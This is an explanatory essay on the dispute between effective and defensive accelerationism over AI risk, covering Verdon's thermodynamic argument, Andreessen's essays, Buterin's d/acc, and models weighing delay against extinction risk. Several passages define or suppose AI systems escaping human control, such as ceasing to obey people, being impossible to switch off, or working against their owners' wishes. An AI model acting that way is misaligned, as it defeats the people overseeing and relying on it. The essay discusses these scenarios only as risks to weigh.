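# Defensive accelerationism versus effective accelerationism on AI risk

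## What effective and defensive accelerationism are

Effective accelerationism and defensive accelerationism are two programs for developing technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible through free competition. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen argued for techno-optimism, the view that technology and free markets together solve material problems and that nobody should slow them down. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, responded that November with *My techno-optimism* (2023), which proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. Buterin also wants fast progress, but he would speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, rather than all technologies.

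### The people and their positions

Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, launched e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Nadia Asparouhova tells the story in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, winter 2024). By his own account, Verdon worked in machine learning at a large technology company for three years, quit in disgust, moved back in with his parents and bought $100,000 worth of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, to start a company from home. While he still had the job, early in the Covid pandemic, he joined late-night conversations on Twitter's voice chat with other engineers who were bored and frustrated at big firms. Many used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. E/acc came out of those conversations, and Verdon announced it in May 2022 in a tweet he later admitted was partly a joke. Forbes published his real name against his will in December 2023. Studio Dirt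 described him at the time as a former Google quantum computing engineer with an AI hardware startup. He still headed the startup, Extropic, in 2026.

The name "effective accelerationism" combines "accelerationism" and "effective altruism" as a jab at effective altruists. Accelerationism, which most people associate with the British philosopher Nick Land, is the idea that capitalism and technology are remaking society and that the process should go faster. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them count advanced AI among the greatest dangers.

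Verdon's best-known co-founder writes under the pseudonym Bayeslord. Both men have said repeatedly that they support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human welfare. Bayeslord compared it to reliability engineering and called it valuable. They object to people using fear as the main guide to what they build.

E/acc has no list of policies, and Verdon calls it a "meta philosophy". The closest thing it has to a creed is a set of point-form notes in his newsletter, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The notes describe companies and states as a kind of organism that competes for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to whichever of these organisms uses them best. Verdon bases this on an argument from thermodynamics. He thinks central control interferes with this process, so it is best to let the free market discover what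 a new technology is good for. He is also not particularly attached to the human body as the home of intelligence, and expects that consciousness will have to move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars.

Andreessen created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (Shin, 2023). His first long essay on AI, *Why AI Will Save the World*, treats AI as something that people own and control like any other technology, and dismisses killer robots as movie fiction (Andreessen, 2023). Four months later, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* widened the subject to technology as a whole in a long series of short declarations, many of which begin "We believe" (Andreessen, 2023). Its central image is the techno-capital machine, a term Andreessen takes from Land for markets and technology driving each other's growth without central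 direction.

The manifesto and e/acc are distinct but allied. Andreessen closes with a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", whose work he recommends in place of footnotes. The first two names are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith, and the list also includes Land. The technology news site 404 Media, in *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration*, describes Andreessen as formalizing a position that had already caught on among tech executives and e/acc accounts. Andreessen reasons mostly from economists such as Friedrich Hayek and David Ricardo, while Verdon reasons mostly from physics. The two can agree on nearly every question of policy, but they want different futures. Andreessen insists that the machines work for us and that humans will always be the masters of technology, whereas Verdon is willing to see intelligence leave the human form behind.

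Buterin was 19 when he created Ethereum, which Fortune (2023) called the second most valuable blockchain in the world. (A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner controls it.) His reply to Andreessen runs to about 10,000 words, and much of it is sympathetic. The "d" in d/acc, he explains, can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, an older idea from effective altruist writing: speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. Buterin's own candidates include

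- physical infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail
- air filtering, early detection and fast vaccines against pandemics
- computer security and cryptography
- tools that help people judge disputed claims, such as the Community Notes that users attach to misleading posts on Twitter.

A sequel, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), illustrates success with a scenario set in 2042, when a new virus is spreading. The day after scientists identify its sequence, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it. Filtered indoor air has already slowed transmission, enough people put on a mask when the tester beeps or stay home when they test positive, and two months later the outbreak is over.

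In the same essay, Buterin explains the program by describing what happens when each part is removed. Without the preference for defense, it is roughly a decentralized e/acc. He thinks that might prevent one group from ruling everyone, but the danger of catastrophe would persist in a world where attack is easy. Without decentralization, safety depends on a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. Without acceleration, the program becomes an attempt to slow technology down, which he thinks is costly and impossible to sustain over the long run. In *My techno-optimism*, he told e/acc supporters that d/acc is a "subspecies" of their own view, only more selective and intentional.

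### The texts in order

The dispute runs through five sets of writings and one debate.

- July 2022: the earliest of Verdon's e/acc texts on the newsletter platform Substack, home of the *Notes*.
- 6 June 2023: Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*.
- 16 October 2023: Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.
- 27 November 2023: Buterin's *My techno-optimism*, the founding text of d/acc.
- 5 January 2025: Buterin's sequel, in which he takes up AI regulation.
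- 25 March 2026: a public debate between Verdon and Buterin, the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026).

The debate ran for more than an hour and a half on a podcast from Andreessen's firm. Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of the firm's cryptocurrency arm, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, joined the two men. They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, and where the two programs overlap.

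### Four terms

An *AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humans go extinct. For example, the AI systems running most of the world's factories, power grids and armies might stop obeying people, with nobody able to switch them off.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A world dictatorship with surveillance so complete that no opposition could ever form again would qualify, even if everyone survived. Buterin worries about this separately from AI takeover, since humans would remain in charge. He doesn't count climate change as an existential risk, writing that it could plausibly kill more people than major wars have and still come nowhere near ending humanity. Andreessen dislikes the phrase "existential risk" itself, and lists it with "sustainability"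 and "tech ethics" among the names for what he calls a campaign of demoralization against technology.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price does not reflect it. Before the Great Smog of 1952, for example, the price Londoners paid for coal did not include the harm its smoke did to their neighbors.

The *offense-defense balance* is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to protect, given the available technology. Mail-order synthesis of genetic sequences tips the balance toward attack if it lets a malicious buyer get what they need to make a virus within days, while cheap air filters and quick vaccines tip it back. Buterin uses "attack" broadly to mean anything done to people that goes against their interests and that they feel a need to react to, so a scam or a flood of spam counts as well as an invasion.

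### What the two sides share and what they dispute

Both sides reject degrowth, the proposal that societies should deliberately produce and consume less. Andreessen names it among his enemies, along with deceleration and depopulation. Verdon, quoted in The New Atlantis, says that "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". E/acc supporters call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, but the label doesn't fit Buterin. He opens his case with a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the world wars and the great famines appear as dips in an enormous rise, and he concludes that even a decade of delay would be incredibly harmful. He says it is with a heavy heart that he stops short of enthusiasm for every kind of progress, and he singles out AI as a technology that calls for caution.

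Three questions divide them.

The two movements disagree about whether markets select safe technologies. Verdon and Andreessen trust competition to find the valuable uses of an invention and to punish sellers who get it wrong. Andreessen describes the market as a discovery machine, in which sellers who fail to attract customers must adapt or leave. Buterin accepts that markets have done a great deal of good but denies that the pursuit of profit will automatically lead to the right technologies. He says people have to choose them deliberately, and he is willing to accept some government intervention where cultural pressure fails.

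Whether the direction of progress matters as much as its speed is a separate question from whether markets choose that direction well. A person could believe that direction matters a great deal and that markets choose it well, or could doubt the market's choices but doubt even more that anyone else would choose better. Verdon's notes lean toward the second view. He argues that societies are too complex and too hard to observe for a planner's simple model to steer them. Andreessen sees less need to choose a direction, since he believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including the problems that technology creates. Buterin argues that some kinds of technology improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people can tell them apart well enough to act on the difference. He concedes that the sorting will be imperfect. For instance, nuclear weapons favor attack,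 while he classes nuclear power as neutral.

Andreessen denies that AI takeover is a real risk, on the ground that AI is a tool with human owners. Buterin thinks AI may be a new type of mind with a serious chance of surpassing human abilities, and that people could end up extinct or living as something like pets. Verdon rejects the alarm, but he also expects higher forms of intelligence to win out over time and does not insist that they be human, so part of his disagreement with Buterin is about whether a future dominated by machines would be a loss. Buterin argues that d/acc would be worth pursuing even if the fears about AI proved largely unfounded, because pandemics, hackers and overly powerful governments would still be threats.

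## 2022: why e/acc holds that progress needs no steering

Verdon and Bayeslord published their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022. They admit the short notes were hastily assembled, but use them to explain why e/acc opposes steering technology. They argue that nature already tends to produce systems that grow and become more intelligent, that free markets continue this tendency, and that people should speed it up. Verdon has kept to this argument. When he debated Buterin on the a16z crypto show in March 2026, the first topic after the opening was thermodynamics.

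### The argument step by step

The argument relies heavily on two terms from thermodynamics. Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, like the energy in sunlight or food. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out, and it increases whenever free energy turns into waste heat. For example, a car turns the free energy in gasoline into motion and warm air, and the warm air can't power another car.

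In the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord reason as follows:

1. Matter that receives a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and turns it into heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Living things do this very well, and many copies of a living thing do it faster than one. Replication and evolution are therefore special cases of the same tendency.
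3. Intelligence is a quicker form of adaptation. An animal that can learn where the water is does not have to wait for natural selection to breed the knowledge into its descendants.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms", made up of many intelligent agents, and capitalism is the intelligence that sorts the useful ones from the rest.
5. People should help this process along, and in doing so follow what the two men call the "will of the universe".

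England's physics supports at most the claim about matter and energy. The account of intelligence is a hypothesis in biology, and the account of capitalism is an analogy between an economy and a mind. The instruction to speed things up is an ethical claim, which no measurement could confirm.

### What England's physics shows

England starts from an equation that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. Crooks compared a process with the same process running backward, like a film in reverse. If the forward process gives off an amount of heat Q to surroundings at temperature T, then

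probability of the forward process ÷ probability of the reverse = e^(Q/kT)

where k is a constant of nature and kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random jostling. A process that gives off ten times kT is about 22,000 times likelier than its reverse. Billiard balls that roll to a stop give off vastly more than that through friction, which is why nobody has seen the cloth on a table kick the balls back to where they started.

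A ball on a shaken tray full of dips illustrates England's addition. A shake can throw the ball over a ridge into the next dip. If the ball then loses that energy as heat, it can't use it to jump back. Changes that happen while a system is absorbing and shedding a lot of energy therefore tend to last, and as they accumulate, the system can come to look well adapted to its energy source. In an experiment England cites, 40 metal beads in oil under a strong voltage moved from a random arrangement into branching chains, which carried the current more easily and gave off heat faster.

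Verdon's argument draws on real physics, but he claims more than England does. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, in an episode recorded in December 2023, Verdon said that arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are "exponentially more likely". Crooks's exponential compares a process with its own reverse, not one future with another. To compare two futures, England has to include the internal energy of each and the barriers to reaching it. Extra dissipation makes an outcome more likely only when these other factors are equal. England treats the idea that they often are as a speculative hypothesis, which researchers have to test one system at a time.

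The LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* applies the theory to larger systems. The essayist finds no mistake in England's derivation but doubts that it can predict much about life. Ground with a tree on it and bare soil both eventually turn nearly all the sunlight they receive into heat. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as Earth but has no life. The theory also requires an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has no known outside source.

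If producing entropy were the goal, life would be a poor way to pursue it, because black holes account for far more. The essayist imagines a civilization that uses all the energy in the galaxy and, to save an inhabited system, stops two black holes from merging. Stopping the merger would prevent more entropy than the civilization could produce in three trillion years.

England himself is cautious in his claims about life. In Science Focus' *The origin of life*, he points out that something could be very good at harvesting energy without being able to copy itself, and he does not claim to know how life's various features first came together. A commenter on the LessWrong essay quotes his 2015 warning that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". In *Statistical physics of self-replication*, England derived in 2013 a lower bound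 on the heat that anything must give off when it replicates. A bacterium must give off at least that much heat to divide, but it does not follow that bacteria that give off more will divide more.

Verdon has a reasonable answer to the black hole objection. He and Bayeslord want civilization to capture free energy and convert it "to utility", which a black hole does not do. He also told Fridman that his claim is only statistical, so lifeless planets do not refute it. But England's equations have no term for utility. They don't distinguish a city from a desert that gives off the same heat, so a preference for the city needs some other basis.

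### Why the physics does not settle how fast to go

A physical tendency can be certain but extremely slow. At room temperature and pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, but it doesn't noticeably turn into graphite because its atoms would have to cross a high energy barrier to rearrange themselves. Ordinary thermodynamics determines which changes can happen by themselves, while their speed depends on such barriers, which scientists study separately in kinetics. Faster change isn't better in any physical sense either, since a log gives off the same heat in a stove as in a house fire.

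Verdon could fairly reply that he relies on a newer branch of thermodynamics, which does deal with finite periods. England's work in that branch shows that assembling something faster, with the same yield and durability, generally loses more energy as heat. This result doesn't settle whether the extra speed is worth the energy.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon argues for speed mostly without appealing to physics. He says civilization must "grow or die", that delay would deprive future people of enormous benefits (Andreessen made delay central to his case in 2023), and that a more capable humanity could better withstand a shock from a rogue AI or from aliens. These arguments concern benefits and harms, so an opponent can answer them by pointing to the dangers that would also arrive sooner.

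Verdon does make one physical argument about speed. Controlling the world requires information about it, and gathering that information takes computation and energy. He spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter. He thinks people who fear a sudden leap, in which an AI reaches human level and is soon assembling tiny robots, underestimate how many experiments or demanding simulations it would need. This argument is more useful than the appeal to the will of the universe, because researchers could in principle check it. But he gives no figure for the minimum computation or energy needed, so we can't tell whether it would slow an AI by days or by decades.

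### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

Verdon and Bayeslord base their preference for competition on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. As they state it, the theorem links how fast a population's average fitness changes to how much fitness varies within the population. Fitness here means the average number of copies an individual leaves in the next generation.

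Suppose two equally common variants have fitness 1.0 and 1.2, and their offspring inherit their fitness exactly. Average fitness is 1.1. If there are 100 of each, the next generation has 100 of the less fit variant and 120 of the fitter one, so the fitter variant makes up 54.5 percent of the population. The new average is 0.455 × 1.0 + 0.545 × 1.2, or about 1.109.

The theorem gives the same increase in the average. Each variant is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance, which is the average squared distance, is 0.01. Dividing 0.01 by the average of 1.1 gives 0.009.

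If the two variants had fitness 0.8 and 1.4, the average would still start at 1.1, but the variance would be 0.09 and the average would rise to about 1.18. If both had fitness 1.1, nothing would change. Verdon and Bayeslord take this to mean that an economy with many firms trying different things will improve faster than one in which regulators make everybody do the same thing. Selection also reduces variety. In the original example, the faster variant eventually takes over, the average reaches 1.2, and progress stops until a new variant appears. This is why Verdon and Bayeslord put so much weight on the freedom to experiment.

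The arithmetic is sound, but "fitness" means only success at spreading. Suppose two strains of flu are equally common, and a patient with one strain infects 1.0 other people on average while a patient with the other infects 1.2. As before, the average rises from 1.1 to 1.109, but here that means the outbreak gets worse. The theorem shows that competition is good for people only if what spreads is also what helps them.

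Verdon and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks both see AI development as an evolutionary process, but Hendrycks expects natural selection to favor AIs over humans, possibly to the point of human extinction. When Lex Fridman raised this argument on his podcast, Verdon replied that people are doing the selecting. Companies keep running the AI models that customers find useful, much as people turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them.

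The comparison with dogs is a good one, and it doesn't depend on central planning, since no authority designed the dog. But owners decided which animals could breed and knew roughly what they wanted, so a great many people steered the dog's evolution. The comparison is reassuring as long as humans can choose which AIs continue, and Hendrycks worries that they will lose that power.

### The case against top-down control

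Even someone who wants to steer may be unable to do it well. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contain several reasons why a government trying to direct a society from the top will fail:

- Officials see only part of what is going on, and information loses accuracy as it passes up through the ranks.
- They use crude models, which cover the direct effect of a new rule and perhaps one further consequence. An official who caps rents may foresee lower rents and less building, but miss what people do next.
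- Society is chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that a small error in describing it now grows into a large error in predicting it later.
- When one person or office controls everything, corruption there damages everything below.

Verdon and Bayeslord add that total surveillance would not solve the problem, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to models simple enough for a human to understand. They also expect officials to make their own job easier by eliminating variety, which slows adaptation, as the Fisher example suggests.

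Verdon argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that central planning would be difficult even with an AI as the planner. If all 10,000 employees of a company reported directly to an AI chief executive, he said, it would struggle to combine their information and direct everybody. Real companies work in layers. Engineers fix problems in their own code within the day, while a manager checks on five of them once a week and looks further ahead. He sees the same pattern in quantum computers, where the best error-correction systems are also local and layered, and where a single central corrector would bring down the whole machine if it failed.

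Layers still have a top, so this is an argument for dividing control rather than abolishing it. Verdon seems to accept that. He told Fridman that the best balance between centralization and decentralization is "always somewhere in the middle", and that e/acc pushes toward disorder because he thought Silicon Valley had gone too far the other way. A footnote to the 2022 notes similarly describes an archipelago of "network states", communities founded online with different systems of government, which would compete for members and money. Verdon objects less to people making rules than to one body making them for everyone, and he counts control of AI by a few companies and a government among the biggest existential risks.

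Verdon refuses to estimate the chance that AI will kill most people because he thinks society is too chaotic for anyone to calculate it. If so, nobody can calculate that free competition will turn out well either. He would probably answer that a market doesn't need a forecast, since people in it try many things and drop the ones that fail. This is a very good answer for restaurants and phones. When a bad restaurant closes, its customers eat elsewhere and other owners learn from it. But trial and error fails when a mistake leaves nobody to learn from it, and people who worry about AI have that kind of mistake in mind. Many safety rules also need little forecasting, such as a city's requirement that buildings have fire exits, which doesn't depend on knowing which building will burn.

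### Successors that are not biological

The most contested line in the notes is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips. Verdon and Bayeslord contrast this position with transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings with technology and which they consider too attached to the human form. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist.

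He argues for leaving biology behind partly because most free energy lies beyond the solar system. He also compares the belief that intelligence should stay human to the old belief that the sun goes around the Earth. He and Bayeslord write that humans would never have existed if every species in our ancestry had feared the species that branched off from it. This is odd reassurance, because in a handover to machines we would be in the position of those earlier species, which had no reason to be glad that they gave way to us.

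The notes don't call for anyone to die, and readers disagree about how much the passage concedes. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon said the likeliest future is one in which humans augment themselves with AI, a process he thinks began with phones, and live alongside other, fully non-biological AIs. Humans might become a small share of all the minds at work. He also does not regard himself as "an optimum that needs to stick around forever." Buterin, by contrast, wants humans to stay in charge.

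If machines do inherit the future, it matters greatly whether they are conscious. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that acts intelligently but has no inner experience. Zombies could fill a galaxy with activity and invention, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. Verdon and Bayeslord see no need to worry, because they expect conscious minds to outcompete zombies. They suppose that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale, so a mind without it would be less capable.

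They offer no evidence for this, and England's physics can't supply any. England avoids the word "consciousness" altogether as too loaded, according to Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016). Even according to Turing Church's sympathetic *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, understanding how consciousness arises will take new physics. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and few people think the programs enjoy it. If a mind can do a job just as well without experience, and experience uses energy, then selection would favor minds without experience.

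A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, reports that Verdon also argues AI will not kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. Even if that is true, the lower value would make human extinction less likely only if the universe tended toward what is valuable, which is the point in dispute.

### From what happens to what people should do

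Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that a description of what happens cannot, by itself, establish what anyone ought to do. A reader's comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to return its nutrients to the soil. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes the same point by noting that infant death was also common in nature, and people did not accept it.

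A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* complains that e/acc supporters respond to this objection by changing the subject, and insist that anyone who fights the universe will lose. Verdon made a similar argument to Fridman, saying that people can choose whether to believe in gravity but not whether to obey it. But if growth were as certain as gravity, there would be little point in urging people to speed it up. Verdon fears that people will choose to slow down, and if they can, they need a reason not to. People can also manage the effects of a law they can't escape, as they do with gravity when they build parachutes.

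Verdon gave a better reply in the same interview. He said the process that produced life and civilization "is good and we should keep it going", and called this the core thesis of e/acc. This version avoids the fallacy because physics describes the process, and the judgment that it is good is a separate premise. Verdon defends that premise by arguing that people cooperate more when there is more to go around and fight over shares when there is less, and that consciousness is precious and will be safer if it spreads. Many people who have never heard of e/acc would agree with both claims. But these reasons make growth good only where it serves cooperation and consciousness, so somebody has to check whether it does and change course where it doesn't.

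Verdon hopes to avoid such judgments by measuring progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use, from all the sunlight that reaches their planet up to the output of a whole galaxy. He prefers it to happiness, which people could fake by scrolling TikTok forever, and says there are not many ways to game it. But one very easy way is to wire a field of solar panels to electric heaters in an empty desert, which would count for as much as wiring the same panels to a hospital.

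The remaining argument appeals to self-interest. Verdon told Fridman that whatever grows fastest will dominate the future, so people can either join in or be left behind. If the prediction is right, this is logical advice for anyone who wants to be among the survivors. It gives much less guidance to someone who wants the survivors to be human, or at least able to feel, because Verdon's physics guarantees neither.

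## June to October 2023: Andreessen on AI fears and the cost of delay

Andreessen also wants companies to develop AI quickly, but he argues from economics and history instead of physics. Shin reported in June 2023 that he wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. The essay covers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful speech, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen accepts only the last, and thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He thinks the greatest danger is that China will dominate AI before the West does. In October, he went further and described slowing AI down as a way of killing people.

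### Why Andreessen calls killer AI a category error

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that people who fear a murderous AI are making a category error, which means giving something a property that nothing of its kind could have, such as a weight to a number. Animals fight to survive, he reasons, because billions of years of evolution favored the ones that did, but an AI has no such history. He concludes that because AI is mathematics and code, running on machines that people build, own and control, it has no goals and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will."

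This isn't reassuring, because a machine can be dangerous without having desires. A chess program doesn't want anything in the way a hungry animal does, but it will still take your queen if that helps it win. The danger depends on whether an AI can pursue an outcome its owners didn't intend, and researchers can test that without deciding whether the AI is alive.

Andreessen's descriptions of AI are also hard to reconcile with each other. He compares AI to a toaster in the June essay, but in the manifesto he writes that engineers are "literally making sand think". The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who critically annotated the June essay, found the same problem within it. When Andreessen describes the benefits of AI, every child gets an "infinitely compassionate" tutor, but when he describes the risks, AI is only code. Jacobs doesn't expect AI to kill everyone either, but he objects that Andreessen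 mostly insults the people who do.

Andreessen makes a better point when he asks what hypothesis the people who fear AI are proposing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. People who want governments to restrict AI should try to answer these questions. But his own view that AI can't have goals of its own needs testing too. If he is right, nobody should ever observe an AI working against its owners' wishes to get something done, and a few clear cases would count heavily against him.

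### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen borrows an idea from economics to explain who promotes fear of AI. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, many Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining society. Bootleggers benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists of AI truly believe it threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He also counts many paid AI safety researchers and ethicists as bootleggers.

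Andreessen expects the bootleggers to win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Its supporters promised to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he points out that the same banks are now much larger.

This is a sensible warning about how to write AI laws. If every developer needed a $50 million license, Google could afford one but a startup with ten employees could not. But we can't judge whether a danger is real by who would profit from a rule against it. Companies that make fire sprinklers, for example, profit from building codes that address a real risk of fire.

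Andreessen accepts this in principle, and writes that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives. But much of his discussion of extinction is about motives. He suggests that AI developers who warn about their own work are boasting about its importance, and compares the AI risk movement to an apocalypse cult. Jacobs replies that Andreessen never examines his own interests, although his firm invests in AI companies and will profit if they succeed. A financial interest doesn't show that either Andreessen or a salaried safety researcher is wrong.

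### Dispersed knowledge and the 2 percent figure

Drawing on Hayek, Andreessen first argues for markets in the manifesto on the grounds that central planners will always fail, because people close to the buyer have the useful information. Suppose frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop. The price of beans rises, and a café owner in Oslo who has never heard of the frost buys a little less. No official has to learn about the frost, work out how much coffee is missing and decide who should go without. Andreessen also argues that markets discipline sellers, since those who ignore their customers lose them.

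Both mechanisms depend on people who buy and sell. The café owner can drop a bad supplier, but a family whose river the supplier pollutes can't, because they were never its customers. That November, Buterin took up the question of whether markets can nevertheless select safe technologies.

Andreessen uses similar economics to dismiss the fear of mass unemployment. Under David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, a surgeon who types faster than an assistant should still hire the assistant to type, because each hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Andreessen infers that free markets guarantee high employment whatever machines can do. The principle shows that both sides can gain from the trade, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum wage. If software could type a page for one cent, the assistant could charge no more than about a cent a page.

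Drawing on the economist William Nordhaus, Andreessen writes that creators of technology capture only about 2 percent of the economic value it creates, so innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio." According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, which Andreessen linked to in June, Nordhaus estimated the share at 2.2 percent for American businesses outside farming over the whole postwar period.

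Suppose a company invents a way to make a $100 lamp for $90. The invention creates $10 of surplus per lamp for the company and its customers to divide. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7 percent of the surplus at first, which would be 70 cents, so the lamp would sell for $90.70. The company's share then shrinks as rivals catch up, and averages about 2.2 percent over the life of the invention.

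Nordhaus was partly asking whether the dot-com boom made sense. Between 1995 and 2000, the market value of "new economy" firms rose by roughly $6 trillion. He showed that a rise of about that size would be reasonable if the firms could keep 90 percent of the surplus they created, about 40 times the share innovators had kept in the past.

Andreessen reports the estimate accurately, but it covers only the gains to companies and their customers, without subtracting harm to anyone else. If the lamp company had saved its $10 by dumping solvent in a river, the surplus under Nordhaus's method would be the same size and divided the same way. An invention could create $100 billion of value for buyers and sellers and do $150 billion of damage to other people, and the company would still earn its $2 billion and so have a reason to sell it.

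The figure supports part of Andreessen's case. If innovators receive so little of the benefit they create, markets probably produce too little innovation, and slowing it further could lose society large benefits. But the figure is an average over decades of ordinary inventions, so it doesn't show whether a particular new technology does more good than harm.

### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder." His examples are deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

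Andreessen is right that deaths from delay matter. If a regulator takes an extra year to approve a good heart drug, some patients die who would have lived, and their deaths matter even though nobody can identify them afterward. But murder means killing someone on purpose, and a regulator who waits for trial results is trying to save lives. The accusation would also apply to nearly everyone. An investor who funds a photo-sharing app instead of a cancer laboratory also prevents a cure from existing, and few people would call that murder. If delay that leads to deaths is murder, then releasing an AI too early and killing people with it is murder too. The word would fit the company that released it better than the regulator, because the company's own product caused the deaths.

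How many lives delay would cost is a more useful question. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Then a year's delay costs 6 million lives, about as many people as live in Denmark. But human extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, so the delay breaks even if it reduces the risk of extinction by

6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

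or about 1 chance in 1,400. A delay that cut the risk from 5 percent to 4.9 percent would save more lives, on average, than it cost.

The result depends heavily on several assumptions.

- If AI prevented every death instead of a tenth of them, the break-even point would be ten times higher, at about 0.7 points. If it prevented 1 death in 100, it would be 0.007 points.
- The calculation treats all deaths alike. Suppose AI gives each person it saves 10 more years, while extinction takes an average of 40 years from everybody. Counting years instead of lives, the break-even point falls to about 0.02 points.
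- The delay has to make AI safer. If developers spend the year building the same system in secret, 6 million people die for nothing.
- It counts only people now alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a much smaller reduction in risk.

Andreessen would reject the calculation because he thinks the risk of extinction from AI is essentially zero. If he is right, delay could not reduce the risk, and waiting even a day would be a pure loss. So his accusation of murder depends on his claim that killer AI is a category error. Anyone who thinks there is even a 1 percent chance that he is wrong has to ask how much of that risk a delay would remove.

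### What changes when future people count

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that each second of delay in settling the stars forfeits an enormous number of possible lives, because a civilization spread across them could support so many people. Verdon makes a similar argument for haste, but Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few million years would waste only a small fraction of what is possible, while extinction would waste all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

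Andreessen should find this argument hard to dismiss, because he also wants a much larger population. He writes in the manifesto that Earth could easily support 50 billion people, with many more on other planets. None of them would live if humanity died out first.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs the risk of extinction against the gains from growth. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1 percent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should use the AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, and society should shut the AI down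 at once.

In Jones's model, society should eventually stop running the AI even if the risk of extinction is only 1 percent a year. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on gamma (γ), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. With γ = 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction.

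Jones then treats extinction as a single risk that everyone faces when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies hardly any risk. Medical advances justify much more, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. The manifesto's promise to make everything as cheap as pencils is therefore a much weaker reason for haste than its promise of cures.

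Jones made up the 1 and 2 percent risks to show how the model works. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, though he notes that many people would consider extinction worse. When he gives future generations more weight, the acceptable risk falls without medical progress but rises above 90 percent with it, because those generations would live longer too. This doesn't contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument, because the two compare different choices. In the second model, a society that declines AI gives up its medical benefits forever, whereas a society that delays AI gets them later.

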